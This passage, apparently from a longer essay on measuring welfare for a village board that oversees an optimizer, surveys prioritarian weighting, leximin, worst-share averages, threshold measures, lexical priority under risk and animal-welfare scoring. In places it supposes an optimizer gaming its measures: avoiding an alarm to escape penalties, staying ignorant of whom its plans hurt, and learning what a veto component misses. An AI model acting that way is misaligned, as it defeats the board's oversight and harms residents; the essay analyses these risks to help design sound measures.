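Even if the board solved these problems and had a true rating for every resident in every period, it would still have to turn 10,000 numbers into a judgement. One proposal is to add them up, but give a gain more weight the worse off its recipient is. Derek Parfit brought this view, called *prioritarianism*, to prominence in a 1991 lecture.

Parfit borrowed an example from the philosopher Thomas Nagel in which a parent must choose between the city, where a seriously ill child can get treatment, and the suburbs, where a healthy child would be happier. In the city the healthy child's wellbeing is 20 and the ill child's is 10. In the suburbs the figures are 25 and 9. The suburbs have the higher total, 34 against 30, but a prioritarian may still choose the city, because one point for the ill child can matter more than five for the healthy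 one. For Parfit, this extra weight depends on how badly off the ill child is, not on how the two children compare. He gave the analogy of people at high altitudes, who find it hard to breathe and would find it just as hard if nobody lived lower down.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prioritarianism as a Theory of Value* (2025) gives the standard formula. Each outcome gets the score

g(w₁) + g(w₂) + … + g(wₙ),

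where each w is one person's wellbeing, and g is a function that always rises but gets flatter as it does so (it is *strictly concave*). Any such function satisfies the *Pigou-Dalton condition*. This says that moving wellbeing from a better-off person to a worse-off one is an improvement if the giver loses exactly what the receiver gains, the gap between them shrinks and nobody else is affected. Moving three points turns levels of 10 and 2 into 7 and 5. The total is 12 either way, so a utilitarian is indifferent. If g is the square root, the score rises from 4.58 to 4.88.

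The condition does not specify how much priority to give. With the square root, the suburbs still score higher than the city in Nagel's example, 8 to about 7.6.

### A curve that works below zero

Economists often weight incomes with a power function associated with Anthony Atkinson, g(w) = w^(1-c)/(1-c), where a higher c gives more priority to the poor. When c is 1, they use the logarithm instead. This works for incomes because they are usually positive, but welfare ratings can be negative, and a rating of -10 has no real square root or logarithm. Other values of c can give absurd results. With c = 2, the function becomes -1/w, so -10 scores +0.1 and +5 scores -0.2, which ranks agony above contentment.

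Adding a constant to every rating to make them all positive does not help much, because the result depends on the constant. If the board uses logarithms and adds 10 to each rating, -10 becomes 0, whose logarithm is minus infinity, so a single moment of agony makes a life infinitely bad. If it adds 11 instead, Spiked scores 271.7, which is higher than Steady's 270.8.

An exponential function avoids this:

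g(w) = -exp(-kw).

The function -exp(-kw) is defined for every rating w, and it rises more and more slowly as w increases. The positive number k sets how much priority low ratings get. Adding a constant to all the ratings multiplies every term by the same factor, so it never changes a ranking. All the scores are negative, which doesn't matter when the records are equally long. If the lengths differ, the score should use 1 - exp(-kw) instead, so that an extra happy hour doesn't lower the total.

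If the board applies this function to the periods of the running example with k = 0.1, Steady scores -67.0 and Spiked scores -64.9, so Spiked still ranks higher. With k = 0.2, the scores are -44.9 and -50.8, and Steady ranks higher. The two profiles tie when k is about 0.145.

These scores are hard to interpret, so the table converts each one into the constant level that would produce the same score. The table also includes the hip patient, who spends 2 periods at -8 because of surgery.

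| k | Value of a small gain at -10, relative to one at +5 | Steady | Spiked | Hip patient, no surgery | Hip patient, surgery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (plain mean) | 1 | 4 | 4.70 | 1 | 4.74 |
| 0.1 | 4.5 | 4 | 4.33 | 1 | 4.48 |
| 0.2 | 20 | 4 | 3.38 | 1 | 3.89 |
| 0.5 | 1,800 | 4 | -2.23 | 1 | -0.32 |

With k = 0.1, relief from agony counts about four and a half times as much as an ordinary improvement, but Spiked still ranks ahead of Steady. Under the plain total, 14 hours raised from 4 to 5 offset one hour of agony. It takes about 32 such hours with k = 0.1 and about 85 with k = 0.2. Spiked has 49, which is enough in the first case but not the second. A measure with mild priority can therefore hide agony from a board that has been told it favours the worst off.

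The k needed to rank Steady above Spiked rises as periods without agony are added to the record. At k = 0.2, for example, Spiked ranks above Steady again if the record grows to 200 periods and still contains only two of agony. But if k is above about 0.41, the measure ranks the hip operation below leaving the patient as she is, and in the limit, only the worst moment counts. Over 100 periods, then, values between 0.145 and about 0.41 rank Steady above Spiked and still favor the operation.

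The board cannot work out which k to use from the data alone, because choosing k is a moral judgement. The view that 40 slightly better hours make up for an hour of agony is also a moral judgement, and a better pain scale could not show it to be wrong.

But the board has to agree on the scale, including what a -10 means, before it debates k. Otherwise k will correct for compressed pain ratings as well as express priority for the worse off. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a related argument by John Broome, who doubts that prioritarianism differs from utilitarianism, because one could rename g(w) "wellbeing" and add that up. Prioritarians reply that a measure of wellbeing has to be plausible on its own, before anyone decides how much weight the worst off deserve.

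### Whole lives or particular times

So far the weights have applied to periods, but most prioritarians apply them to whole lives. Spiked then ranks above Steady whatever the value of k, because every resident's lifetime average is 4.7 in Spiked and 4 in Steady.

Lifetime weights work better when suffering is concentrated in a few people. At k = 0.2, the village where two residents are always at -10 scores 3.38, below Steady. Weighting moments also gives that village 3.38, but it gives the village where everyone is Spiked the same score, because both villages contain the same ratings.

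The philosopher Dennis McKerlie defends giving extra weight both to worse-off people and to the worse moments in a person's life. In one of his examples, a city gives its young people a high standard of living and crams its old people into miserable retirement homes. Everyone is young and then old, so all lives go equally well overall. McKerlie thinks the city is still unjust, because it neglects people during the part of life when they are badly off.

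*Priority and Time* (McKerlie 1997) makes clear that time-specific priority applies to severe suffering whenever it occurs, not just to present suffering. If a clinic could use its supplies today on one person's milder pain or save them to relieve someone else's severe pain next week, time-specific priority favours waiting. The paper also describes a way to combine this view with priority for people whose lives are worse as a whole. The combined view weights the moments within each life to find how much value the life contains, then gives priority to people whose lives contain less value.

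This two-stage method works well for the village. At k = 0.2, using 1 - exp(-kw), the first stage gives Steady 0.55 per period and Spiked 0.49. The village with two people in permanent agony also averages 0.49, from two lives at -6.4 and ninety-eight at 0.63. Giving any further priority to the worse lives lowers its score. This ranks Steady first, everyone Spiked second and permanent agony for two people last, which is the order many people would choose. However, the method requires someone to choose two curves instead of one.

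Kappel (1997), in *Equality, Priority, and Time*, starts from similar cases but objects to explaining them by equality. If the problem were that some people are worse off than others at a given moment, making everyone else suffer too would be an improvement in one respect, though it would help nobody. Kappel thinks giving priority to the worse off explains the cases better. He extends this idea to a single life with an example in which we can either prevent a drop in someone's wellbeing tomorrow or give them an equally large boost some days later. He expects anyone sympathetic to priority to prevent the drop.

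McKerlie (2001), in *Dimensions of Equality*, reports that Kappel would not apply priority for the worse off to lifetimes at all, and disagrees with him. McKerlie argues that if we can save either a twenty-year-old or a sixty-year-old, the younger person surely has some special claim. If priority explains that claim, it has to apply to whole lives.

In *Health(care) and the temporal subject*, Davies uses two patients who both live to eighty to argue that badly-off moments deserve extra weight. Adali spends her first forty years at 0.2 of full health and the next forty at 0.8. Bilal has perfect health until an accident at forty, and then lives at 0.1. Adali gets the equivalent of 40 healthy years and Bilal 44, so on every lifetime view Adali should be treated first. Davies claims only that Bilal's terrible second half gives us *some* reason to help him, even if a stronger reason outweighs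 it, but no lifetime view can account for that reason.

He also describes a hospital that rations pain relief by lifetime totals. It could give painkillers to someone with mild pain and a long history of it before someone in agony whose life had otherwise been comfortable, which few nurses would think was fair.

Davies's own view is *momentary sufficientarianism*, on which a person's claim to help jumps sharply in strength at any moment when they fall below a certain threshold. One threshold he suggests is the point at which pain becomes intolerable. He considers a woman whose life is very happy except for one moment of agony, and thinks it would be odd to deny that we have a significant reason to prevent that moment. That reason can be outweighed, and she is not owed compensation if nobody could have helped.

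He chooses moments because any longer period would be arbitrary. Averaging over longer periods can also hide agony. Suppose the board divides Spiked into ten blocks of ten periods and averages each block before applying the weights. If both periods of agony fall in the same block, that block averages 2 and the other nine average 5. At k = 0.2, Spiked now scores 4.6 and beats Steady again. Soto (2024), in *Three Kinds of Prioritarianism*, admits that he has no solution to the problem of dividing a life into periods, and compares it to setting a speed limit, where a somewhat arbitrary line can still be useful. That may be true of philosophical principles, but an optimizer that could choose the length of the blocks could easily hide agony.

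### The trouble with delayed gratification

Views that give more weight to bad moments have a serious drawback. They imply that someone who delays gratification can make the outcome worse, even though the delay is better for that person and worse for nobody else (Andrić and Herlitz 2022, *Prioritarianism, timeslices, and prudential value*).

In a made-up example, a student can either take an easy job and live at 4 in each of two periods, or study and live at 1 in the first period and 8 in the second. Studying gives her a total of 9 instead of 8, and nobody else is affected. But at k = 0.2, studying scores the same as living at a constant 3.36, so the measure ranks it below the easy job. Lowering k to 0.1 raises this figure to 3.90, which is still below 4. With the milder weight, the measure therefore accepts Spiked but still ranks studying below the easy job.

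Every strictly concave function has this problem to some degree. Of two plans with the same total, the more uneven one always scores lower. A tiny addition to the uneven plan makes it better for the person, but its score is still lower. Andrić and Herlitz conclude that such views violate *Weak Pareto*, the principle that an outcome is better if it is better for everyone, and are therefore implausible.

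Spiked has the same structure as the student's plan. If a higher total means a better life, all hundred residents are better off in Spiked, and a measure that ranks Steady higher violates Weak Pareto. Anyone who accepts both that principle and the plain total must therefore rank Spiked higher. But this objection shows that weighting misjudges the village only if we already assume that the total is the right measure. The student's case supports Andrić and Herlitz better, because hardly anyone would call her choice a mistake.

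A different curve can separate the two cases. Suppose g is a straight line from +10 down to -5 and nine times as steep below that, so a rating of -10 counts as -50. The student's plan then beats the easy job by 9 to 8, Steady beats Spiked by 400 to 390, and the hip operation beats no surgery by 426 to 100. But above -5 this curve gives no priority to worse-off people, so it does not satisfy the Pigou-Dalton condition there. Using it would also still mean overruling a person who knowingly accepted an hour of agony for the sake of many better hours.

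Weights on whole lives run into a similar problem when there is risk. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses a case from Michael Otsuka and Alex Voorhoeve in which Anandi has an equal chance of developing a severe or a slight impairment, and must choose a treatment before she knows which. The first treatment would leave her at 4 if the impairment is severe and 7 if it is slight. The second would leave her at 2 or 10. Her expected wellbeing is 5.5 with the first and 6 with the second, but if g is the square root, the first has the higher expected score, 2.32 against 2.29. Otsuka and Voorhoeve think it wrong to choose the treatment that is worse for her in expectation, because only her own interests are at stake.

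Some prioritarians answer that priority applies only to conflicts between people. That addresses Anandi's case, but it would not help the village board, because in Spiked the same person suffers and gains, so priority would never apply.

### Is there such a thing as momentary wellbeing?

In *The Passing of Temporal Well-Being*, Bramble argues that only the wellbeing of a whole life matters in itself, and concludes that there is no such thing as wellbeing at a moment. If he is right, there is no momentary wellbeing to give extra weight to.

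Bramble argues that we should not regret or dread misfortunes that later events fully redeem, so that they leave a life no worse overall. He also imagines someone who could make the end of her life much more comfortable by taking a drug that she has campaigned against for decades. If taking it would make her life worse as a whole, he argues, she has most reason to refuse it, however much comfort it would bring. His other objection is that counting moments in addition to lives counts the same good many times over, since an eighty-year life contains about 2.5 billion seconds.

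The last argument does not affect the weighted sums above, because those count each period only once. The campaigner's case is stronger, but she is giving up comfort, and it is much less clear that she should accept agony for her cause. As for redeemed misfortunes, a resident who knew that two hours at -10 were coming would surely dread them, whatever she believed about her life as a whole. Bramble could reply that her dread is irrational or, more plausibly, that agony is rarely redeemed completely.

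But Bramble's view gives little support to the plain total. He thinks that adding a great many barely pleasant moments to a life would make the person little or no more fortunate. Rewatching a favourite sitcom yet again, for example, might add nothing. By the same reasoning, raising 98 ordinary hours from 4 to 5 might do very little for a resident's life, while two hours of agony could mar it. A board that followed him and ignored momentary wellbeing might still reject Spiked.

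### What can a defender of weights say?

McKerlie replies by questioning what is good for the student. He agrees that prudence is about whole lives and requires equal concern for every part of them, but he denies that its goal is the largest total. If bad moments also count for more when a person judges her own life, then Spiked is not better for the residents and there is no conflict with Weak Pareto. Moreno notes in *The (Im)possibility of Prudence* that how to balance wellbeing over time within one life is hotly disputed, so McKerlie is entitled to question whether the largest total is the goal. The drawback is that, with the same weights, the student would also be making a mistake about her own good.

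Soto avoids that problem. For him, the extra weights guide how we should treat other people and are not part of an outcome's value. He points out that objections like Andrić and Herlitz's are aimed at claims about the value of outcomes, which his view does not make. On his view, the student may trade an hour now for a better one later because the life is hers, but someone who makes that trade for her has to consider how badly off she will be in the meantime. This fits the village case well, because the optimizer imposes agony that nobody asked for. His view would still need a way to distinguish a sacrifice that a resident has chosen from one that the optimizer has talked her into.

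Cato and Hirose (2024) also answer Andrić and Herlitz in *Timeslice Prioritarianism, Prudence, and Weak Pareto*, and describe the two principles behind the objection as "purportedly uncontroversial".

### Alarm or objective

A further reply depends on what the board does with the score. A measure is an *objective* if the optimizer ranks outcomes by it and tries to maximize it. It is an *alarm* if a bad value leads the board to investigate. Philosophers similarly distinguish the standard for what makes an outcome better from the procedure people should use to decide, since the best procedure may not apply that standard directly.

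The student's case is a much stronger objection to maximizing the weighted score than to using it as an alarm. An optimizer that maximized the score would steer her away from her degree. If the score only set off an alarm, someone from the board would ask her about it, learn that she was studying, and leave her alone. The alarm also wouldn't violate weak Pareto, because that principle is about which outcomes are better and an alarm does not rank outcomes.

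This also changes which k is best. At 0.5 the measure makes a poor objective, because it ranks the hip operation below no treatment. But suppose the board investigates every record with a weighted score below 0. It would investigate Spiked, at -2.2, and the hip patient, at -0.3, though the hip patient's inquiry would end as soon as somebody spoke to her surgeon. It would not investigate the student, who would score 2.3.

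The score reveals severe suffering only if each record covers a short period. In the earlier example of two hours at -10 and the rest at +5, a weekly record scores -1.2 at k = 0.5, but a yearly one scores 4.3, which looks fine. The score also misses the suffering if residents in agony do not answer their phones, because the remaining reports are all +5 and the score is 5 for any k.

It also matters whether the optimizer is penalized when the alarm goes off. If the board cuts the optimizer's budget or replaces it after each inquiry, the optimizer has a reason to keep the score above 0. Avoiding the alarm then becomes part of its objective, and it may put off the student's degree or the hip operation.

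## Measures based on the minimum, the worst share and a threshold

If the extra weight on bad moments is finite, enough slightly better hours can offset an hour of agony. Some measures prevent this by leaving most or all of the good hours out of the score.

The simplest measure is the *minimum*, the lowest rating in the record. It is 4 for Steady and -10 for Spiked, regardless of how long the record is or how pleasant the other periods are. People often link the rule of maximizing the minimum with John Rawls, although he applied it to the prospects of the worst-off social group, not to moments of experience.

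The minimum shows that somebody was in agony, but not how much agony there was. Among 100 residents, someone will eventually have a kidney stone and report a -10. The minimum cannot fall any further after that, so an optimizer that maximizes it is not penalized for failing to protect anybody else. The minimum also depends on a single rating, so a typing error can lower it to -10 or an unanswered prompt can raise it to 5.

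*Leximin*, which the economist Amartya Sen introduced in 1970, takes account of agony beyond the single worst period. It compares the lowest ratings in two records. If these are equal, it compares the second lowest, and so on until it finds a difference. A record with two periods at -10 therefore ranks above one with three if its third-lowest rating is 5, because the other record's is -10. Leximin uses only the order of the ratings, so its ranking stays the same even if the step from -9 to -10 is larger than the others. Compressing the pain scale can badly distort a total, but it doesn't change leximin's ranking if everyone compresses the scale in the same way.

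But like any rule that compares worst moments first, leximin accepts any amount of suffering at other moments to make the worst one slightly milder. It also rejects the hip operation, because the worst moment is -8 with the operation and 1 without it.

### The mean of the worst share

A less extreme measure, the *mean of the worst share*, averages only the lowest ratings, for example the lowest 5 percent. The table shows this mean for several percentages and includes a record with ten periods of agony instead of Spiked's two.

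| Share averaged | Steady | Spiked | Ten periods at -10, the rest at 5 | Hip patient, no surgery | Hip patient, surgery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst 2% | 4 | -10 | -10 | 1 | -8 |
| Worst 5% | 4 | -1 | -10 | 1 | -0.2 |
| Worst 10% | 4 | 2 | -10 | 1 | 2.4 |
| Worst 20% | 4 | 3.5 | -2.5 | 1 | 3.7 |
| Worst 30% | 4 | 4 | 0 | 1 | 4.1 |
| Worst 50% | 4 | 4.4 | 2 | 1 | 4.5 |

If the share is small, a few periods of agony bring the measure to its lowest possible value. At 2 percent, two periods of agony give the same score as ten. If the share is large, the average includes good periods that offset the agony, and above 30 percent Spiked ranks above Steady again. With shares between about 6.5 and 30 percent, Steady ranks above Spiked and the measure still favours the hip operation. That range depends on the length of the record, because Spiked overtakes Steady once the average covers more than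 30 periods. In a record of 1,000 periods with only two of agony, this happens at any share above 3 percent.

Every point counts equally within the worst share, so better periods can still offset severe ones there. Spiked's worst five periods, two at -10 and three at 5, score the same as five periods at -1.

In finance this measure is called expected shortfall. The Basel Committee, which sets international banking standards, chose it to replace *value at risk*, which gives only the loss at the cut-off point. A board that looked only at the cut-off for the worst 5 percent of ratings in Spiked would see no agony, because the fifth-lowest rating is 5.

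In 2000 the mathematicians R. Tyrrell Rockafellar and Stanislav Uryasev found a form of the measure that a computer can easily maximize. For a worst share q, it is the highest value that

c - (average shortfall below c) / q

reaches for any level c. For Spiked at 5 percent, the best c is 5. Two periods fall short of it by 15 points each, so the average shortfall over 100 periods is 0.3, and 5 - 0.3/0.05 = -1, as in the table. Machine learning researchers use this form to train systems that must perform acceptably even in their worst runs.

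The board would have to apply the measure to individual ratings to reveal brief agony, because averaging the ratings within each life first would hide it, as before.

### Time below a line, and depth below it

A board can fix a level of welfare and measure the share of time people spent below it, rather than fix the share of time and measure how bad it was. With the level at -5, the share is 0 percent for Steady, 2 percent for Spiked and 10 percent for the record with ten periods of agony. This measure keeps rising as agony takes up more time, but it treats -6 and -10 alike. An optimizer that minimized it could let someone fall from -6 to -10 without penalty, and would choose raising one person from -5.5 to -5 over easing another's pain from -10 to -6.

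In 2006, Kahneman and the economist Alan Krueger proposed a related measure, the *U-index*, which is the share of time a person spends in an unpleasant state. People divide their day into stretches and rate several feelings in each, such as happiness, stress and pain. A stretch counts as unpleasant if the strongest feeling was negative. Only the ranking of the feelings matters, so two people who use the scale very differently can still get the same result.

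The U-index is simple, but it ignores how bad the unpleasant time was. It is 2 percent for Spiked and 3 percent for someone with three slightly irritable periods, so Spiked looks better. An hour in which someone rates their pain 5 and their happiness 6 also counts as pleasant.

Economists who study poverty had a similar problem, because the share of people below the poverty line does not reflect how poor they are. James Foster, Joel Greer and Erik Thorbecke solved it in 1984 with a family of measures that add depth. For wellbeing, the formula needs one change. Incomes rarely fall below zero, so the original divides each person's shortfall by the poverty line itself. Here the divisor is the distance from the line to the bottom of the scale, which is 5. Each rating u below -5 then contributes

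((-5 - u) / 5)^α,

all other ratings contribute 0, and the score is the average over all periods. The exponent α sets how much depth matters.

| Record, with all other periods at 5 | α = 0 | α = 1 | α = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 periods at -10 (Spiked) | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| 2 periods at -8 (hip operation) | 2% | 1.2% | 0.72% |
| 2 periods at -6 | 2% | 0.4% | 0.08% |
| 10 periods at -6 | 10% | 2% | 0.4% |

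With α = 0, the score is the share of time below the line. With α = 1, it is depth multiplied by duration, so Spiked is as bad as ten periods at -6. With α = 2, Spiked is as bad as fifty such periods. When α is 1 or more, a rating just below the line hardly counts, so moving the line slightly makes little difference. The measure is also *decomposable*, which means that the village's score is the population-weighted average of its neighbourhoods' scores, so a board can see where the suffering is.

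All of these threshold measures except the U-index give a perfect score to a village where everyone is always at -4.9, so a measure of severe suffering needs to be paired with one that covers the rest of the scale.

In *The Tango of Ethics*, Leighton (2023) writes that no single metric can adequately combine mild, moderate and severe suffering. He suggests that health economists also report years lived with severe suffering (about 7 out of 10 or above) and days lived with extreme suffering (about 9 or above). Counting extreme suffering in days would make even short attacks visible. He doesn't intend this to shift resources substantially away from patients with moderate suffering.

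### Can mild suffering ever add up to agony?

When the measures rank two plans differently, an optimizer can compare severe suffering first and use the total only to break ties. This rule is called *lexical priority*, after the way a dictionary sorts words by their first letter before considering the second. It suits people who believe that agony is worse than any amount of mild discomfort, a view that Knutsson finds plausible.

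The usual argument against it is a chain of small steps. Ten hours at -9 seem worse than one hour at -10. A hundred hours at -8 seem worse than those ten, and so on, with ten times as many hours at each step. After nine steps, the chain reaches a billion hours at -1, or about 114,000 years of mild discomfort. If each step makes things worse, those years must be worse than the hour of agony.

To avoid this conclusion, a defender of lexical priority apparently has to reject one of the steps. If the threshold is -5, for example, one hour at -5.1 would be worse than a century at -4.9.

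Vinding (2020), in *Lexical views without abrupt breaks*, argues that a lexical view need not contain an abrupt break. He relies on a result by the philosophers Gustaf Arrhenius and Wlodek Rabinowicz. Suppose three seconds of torture are worse than any number of stubbed toes, but enough stubbed toes can outweigh one second. If enough one-second episodes can also outweigh an episode of two or three seconds, then there is no abrupt break at any single step from stubbed toes to three seconds of torture.

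This works only if the badness of the third second depends on the first two. If one second of torture is no worse than some number k of stubbed toes, and an evaluator can score each second separately, then three seconds are no worse than 3k stubbed toes, which contradicts the view. *The weight of suffering* uses the same reasoning about populations to show that if some number of tortured lives is worse than any number of barely bad ones, so is a single tortured life. Vinding therefore has to give up separability, the axiom behind the time integral. That may be acceptable, because one version of his view requires the torture to happen to one person without a break, and many people already think an unbroken stretch of pain is worse than the sum of its parts.

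In *Lexicality between mild discomfort and unbearable suffering*, Vinding (2022) collects other replies. One is to accept a sharp line, since nearly everyone already accepts one at zero, where no number of neutral hours is as bad as one slightly unpleasant hour. Severe pain might similarly introduce a new kind of badness that starts small. The comparison is only partly convincing, because hours at -4.9, unlike neutral hours, contain something bad that can add up.

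Another reply is that the total badness of mild pains levels off as their number grows. If the first headache counts as 1, the second as a half, the third as a quarter and so on, all the headaches in the world add up to less than 2. But then the thousandth person's headache counts for almost nothing, merely because other people have headaches.

Vinding prefers to treat the claim that one pain is lexically worse than another as true to a degree. If the claim is true to degree 0.01 for each step in a chain of a hundred small steps, it can be fully true between the first pain and the last. This avoids a sharp cutoff, but an optimizer would still need a rule for what to do when the claim is half true.

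In *A Dilemma for Lexical and Archimedean Views in Population Axiology*, Thornley finds a similar dilemma for views about good lives. On these views, either some good life is better than any number of slightly worse ones, or a great many populations cannot be ranked against each other.

### What no ranking can do

Eckersley (2019), in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, uses theorems by Arrhenius to argue that no measure avoids all these problems when populations can change. Any complete ranking of populations leads to at least one of six conclusions that most people dislike.

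Each of the familiar measures implies a different implausible conclusion. The total implies the Repugnant Conclusion, which says that a large enough population with lives barely worth living is better than a smaller, very happy one. The average implies the Sadistic Conclusion, which says that adding a person in agony can be better than adding people whose lives are worth living. If 100 people live at 8, adding 100 people at 1 lowers the average to 4.5, but adding one person at -10 lowers it only to about 7.8. Leximin implies Extreme Priority, which says that no number of excellent new lives can make up for one person falling from just above zero to just below it.

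Lexical priority for severe suffering does not imply Extreme Priority, since a life just below zero may contain no agony. But a view that breaks ties by total welfare still implies the Repugnant Conclusion for populations without severe suffering.

The proofs of these theorems rely on a cycle. One principle requires A to be better than B, another requires B to be better than C, and another requires C to be better than A. Eckersley proposes leaving some of these comparisons open and proves that at least two must be. If only one were open, the others would settle it. For example, if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C, and nobody can coherently call that comparison unknown.

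He proves a similar result for systems that assign probabilities to rankings. Every ranking violates at least one of the n comparisons in a cycle, so the probabilities of violating each comparison add up to at least 1, and at least one of these probabilities must be 1/n or more. In a cycle of four comparisons, there is at least one principle that the system has a 25 percent or greater chance of violating.

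Eckersley concludes that high-stakes AI systems should not maximize a single complete ranking. A system could act when one option is clearly the most likely to be best, and otherwise request supervision. The hard cases would then go to the village board. He also conjectures that powerful systems with uncertain objectives would be less likely to disempower people.

The theorems do not apply directly to the choice between Steady and Spiked, because most of the six conclusions concern adding people. With a fixed population of 100 residents, the total, leximin and lexical priority each give consistent rankings. The theorems become a problem for the board if the optimizer can influence who is born or who joins the village.

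### Everyday risk

A more practical difficulty with giving strict priority to preventing agony is that almost any action might cause some. Huemer (2010), in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, considers three ways to apply an absolute rule when outcomes are uncertain and rejects all three.

If the rule forbids any risk of harm, the optimizer cannot prescribe a medicine or recommend a walk, because both carry some risk. If it forbids only certain harm, it will almost never apply, because hardly anything is certain. If it forbids risks above some limit, the answer depends on how one divides up the actions. Suppose the limit is 1 in 1,000 and two medical treatments each carry an independent risk of 0.9 in 1,000. Each treatment is permitted when assessed separately, even if the optimizer also gives the other, but giving both is forbidden when assessed as one action, because the combined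 risk is about 1.8 in 1,000.

Limiting the risk to each individual instead would still permit a disaster as long as chance picks the victims, as Huemer shows. He imagines a soldier who can end a war in several ways, under a rule that no innocent person may face more than a 10 percent risk of death. The rule forbids the soldier to shoot one man who has a 10.1 percent chance of being innocent, but allows him to let a computer pick one of ten cities at random and destroy it, killing a million innocent people. In the village, a draw that condemns two of the 100 residents to lifelong agony gives each a risk of only 2 percent, so the rule would permit it too.

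Vinding (2022), in *Lexical priority to extreme suffering*, replies by comparing expected amounts of severe suffering. Suppose we can help either a billion small animals, each with a 10 percent chance of being capable of extreme suffering, or a million larger ones, each with a 51 percent chance. He argues that the small animals should come first, because the expected number capable of extreme suffering is about 100 million, compared with 510,000 for the larger ones. He adds that preventing extreme suffering requires research, institutions and cooperation, so giving it priority would not crowd out everything else. This is a good answer to the objection that the priority is too narrow. But an optimizer that gave extreme suffering lexical priority would still let a one-in-a-billion difference in the risk of agony override any improvement in ordinary life.

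Huemer's own solution gives every reason a finite weight. If a harm that is certain has weight W, a probability p of that harm has weight p × W. For a community of fixed size, this can still be very strict. The village has 10,000 ratings, and a rating that stays at -5 or above can change by at most 15 points, so these changes can add up to at most 150,000 points. If each moment of severe suffering subtracts 200,000 points, no improvement in ordinary hours can make up for one that is certain to happen. A one-in-a-million risk of such a moment subtracts only 0.2 points, so the optimizer can still prescribe medicines that carry this risk. However, the penalty would have to grow with the size of the village and the length of the record.

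In *How to Model Lexical Priority*, Smith (2025) tries to keep a true lexical priority by giving each outcome two scores, one for deaths and one for headaches, and comparing the deaths first. To allow a short drive to buy painkillers, he lets people ignore risks below a very low limit. He then raises a problem for his own proposal. If ten of 10 million pills are poisoned and the limit is one in 5 million, the chance of picking a poisoned pill is one in a million, which is too high to ignore. But the chance of picking any particular poisoned pill is only one in 10 million, so someone who lists the ten pills separately could ignore them all. If they also listed each safe pill separately, they would have to ignore every possible outcome.

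Smith avoids this by deciding which risks to ignore based on how much explanation an outcome would require, rather than how probable it is. A fatal crash on a short drive with a sober driver and a working car would need a special explanation, such as a failed brake. Picking a poisoned pill at random would need no special explanation, however finely the outcomes are divided, so an optimizer could not evade the rule by splitting one risk into many small ones. But the rule would also forbid handing over a pill if only one in 10 million were poisoned, while permitting car journeys that may be more dangerous.

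### Hard limits on what an AI system may do

*Absolutist AI* (Barrington, 2023) argues for training AI systems never to do certain things, whatever the benefits. The paper reports no experiments. Its main argument is that when a system proposes something terrible, the overseer should conclude that the system is probably faulty. Suppose the board thinks there is one chance in a million that two hours of agony for everyone would be for the best, and one in 1,000 that the optimizer has a fault that would make it propose this. If the optimizer does propose it, a fault is about 1,000 times as likely as a good reason, so a ban would almost always prevent a mistake.

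Such a limit would also apply to a system with an accurate welfare score. Barrington gives the example of replacing 100 people with a million artificial beings, each ten times as happy. A system could rate this as an improvement and still be required not to do it.

To deal with risk, Barrington multiplies the number of violations an action might cause by their probability, then rounds the result. If two actions have the same rounded figure, the system chooses the one with the higher expected value. The advantage of rounding the expected number of violations, rather than their probability, is that small chances of very large harms still count. A one-in-a-million chance of killing one person rounds to zero, but the same chance of killing a billion people comes to 1,000 expected deaths.

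This rule can make ignorance useful. Barrington imagines Ronnie, who is aiming a revolver at Amber with one of its 100 chambers loaded. If the loaded chamber is next, pulling the trigger will kill her, but not pulling it will lead to many other deaths. If an empty chamber is next, pulling the trigger will only frighten her. If Ronnie knew which chamber was next, he should not pull the trigger in either case. Because he doesn't know, the rule rounds the 1 percent risk of killing her to zero, and he should pull the trigger because of the lives he might save. Barrington accepts this result and argues that it is not irrational. It should still concern an overseer, because an optimizer under such a rule could get a higher score by not finding out which residents its plans will hurt.

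Small risks also add up. Suppose the optimizer makes 10,000 decisions a day, each with a one-in-100,000 chance of causing an episode of severe suffering. Each risk rounds to zero, but together the decisions cause an episode about every ten days. Barrington suggests making the rounding finer as a system takes more risks. That would stop the system from splitting one harmful act into many small ones, but a system that manages a whole village might soon be unable to do anything.

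Barrington also acknowledges that a system will search for loopholes. One proposed design has a part that maximizes the score and another that vetoes unacceptable risks. The first part should learn not to propose what the second will veto, but it could equally learn what the second fails to detect. If the rule forbids only suffering below -5, the optimizer can still keep people at -4.9 for contrast.

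A rule against inflicting severe suffering can allow for everyday risk if it bans only plans that use suffering as a means to their goal. Medicines and car journeys would be allowed, because they work just as well when nobody gets hurt. For suffering that is a side effect, the board could set a high but finite penalty and apply it to the expected number of episodes across all the optimizer's decisions, so that splitting a risk among several decisions would not lower the penalty. The ban would still need an exception for suffering that a resident accepts for their own benefit.

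Huemer examines a similar proposal, which absolutely forbids only intended harm to innocent people, and objects that it still leaves the question of probability. Someone who deliberately harms a person may not be sure whether that person is innocent. Likewise, an optimizer might deliberately cause discomfort at -4 that has a 10 percent chance of becoming agony. The plan depends on the discomfort but not the agony, so the board would have to decide how likely agony must be for the ban to apply.

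## Combined scores and separate reporting in animal welfare

Farm inspectors already use several of the remedies described so far, including thresholds, extra weight for severe problems and limits on compensation. The best-studied example is Welfare Quality, a European research project that began in 2004 and wrote inspection protocols for cattle, pigs and poultry. Its designers knew that good results could hide bad ones. Welfare Quality's *Assessment protocol for cattle* (2009) states that freedom from disease does not compensate for injuries, or the other way round, but later tests found that it often does.

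### From measures to a class

An inspector on a dairy farm records about thirty measures, such as the percentage of cows that are lame or very thin and whether there are enough water points. The protocol combines these measures in three steps to place the farm in one of four classes.

The first step combines the measures into twelve criteria, such as "absence of injuries", each scored from 0 (the worst situation found on farms) to 100 (no room for improvement). The method varies. For lameness, each moderately lame cow counts 2 and each severely lame cow 7, and a curve converts the weighted percentage into a score. For some diseases, the protocol compares the frequency of each condition with an alarm threshold and counts the alarms. When inspectors score whole groups of animals, the farm gets the lowest score for which at least 15 percent of its animals are in groups with that score or lower.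 If 14 percent of the animals live in terrible pens, the farm's score therefore comes from a better pen. Value at risk, a risk measure that banks used to rely on, has the same weakness.

The second step combines the criteria into four principles: good feeding, good housing, good health and appropriate behaviour. It uses a *Choquet integral*, a weighted average whose weights depend on which scores are lowest. The calculation starts from the lowest score and adds only a fraction of the amount by which the other scores exceed it. For good feeding, a herd that scores 20 for absence of hunger and 100 for absence of thirst gets 20 + 0.27 × 80 = 41.6, well below the plain average of 60. With the two scores swapped, the fraction is 0.12 and the result is 29.6.

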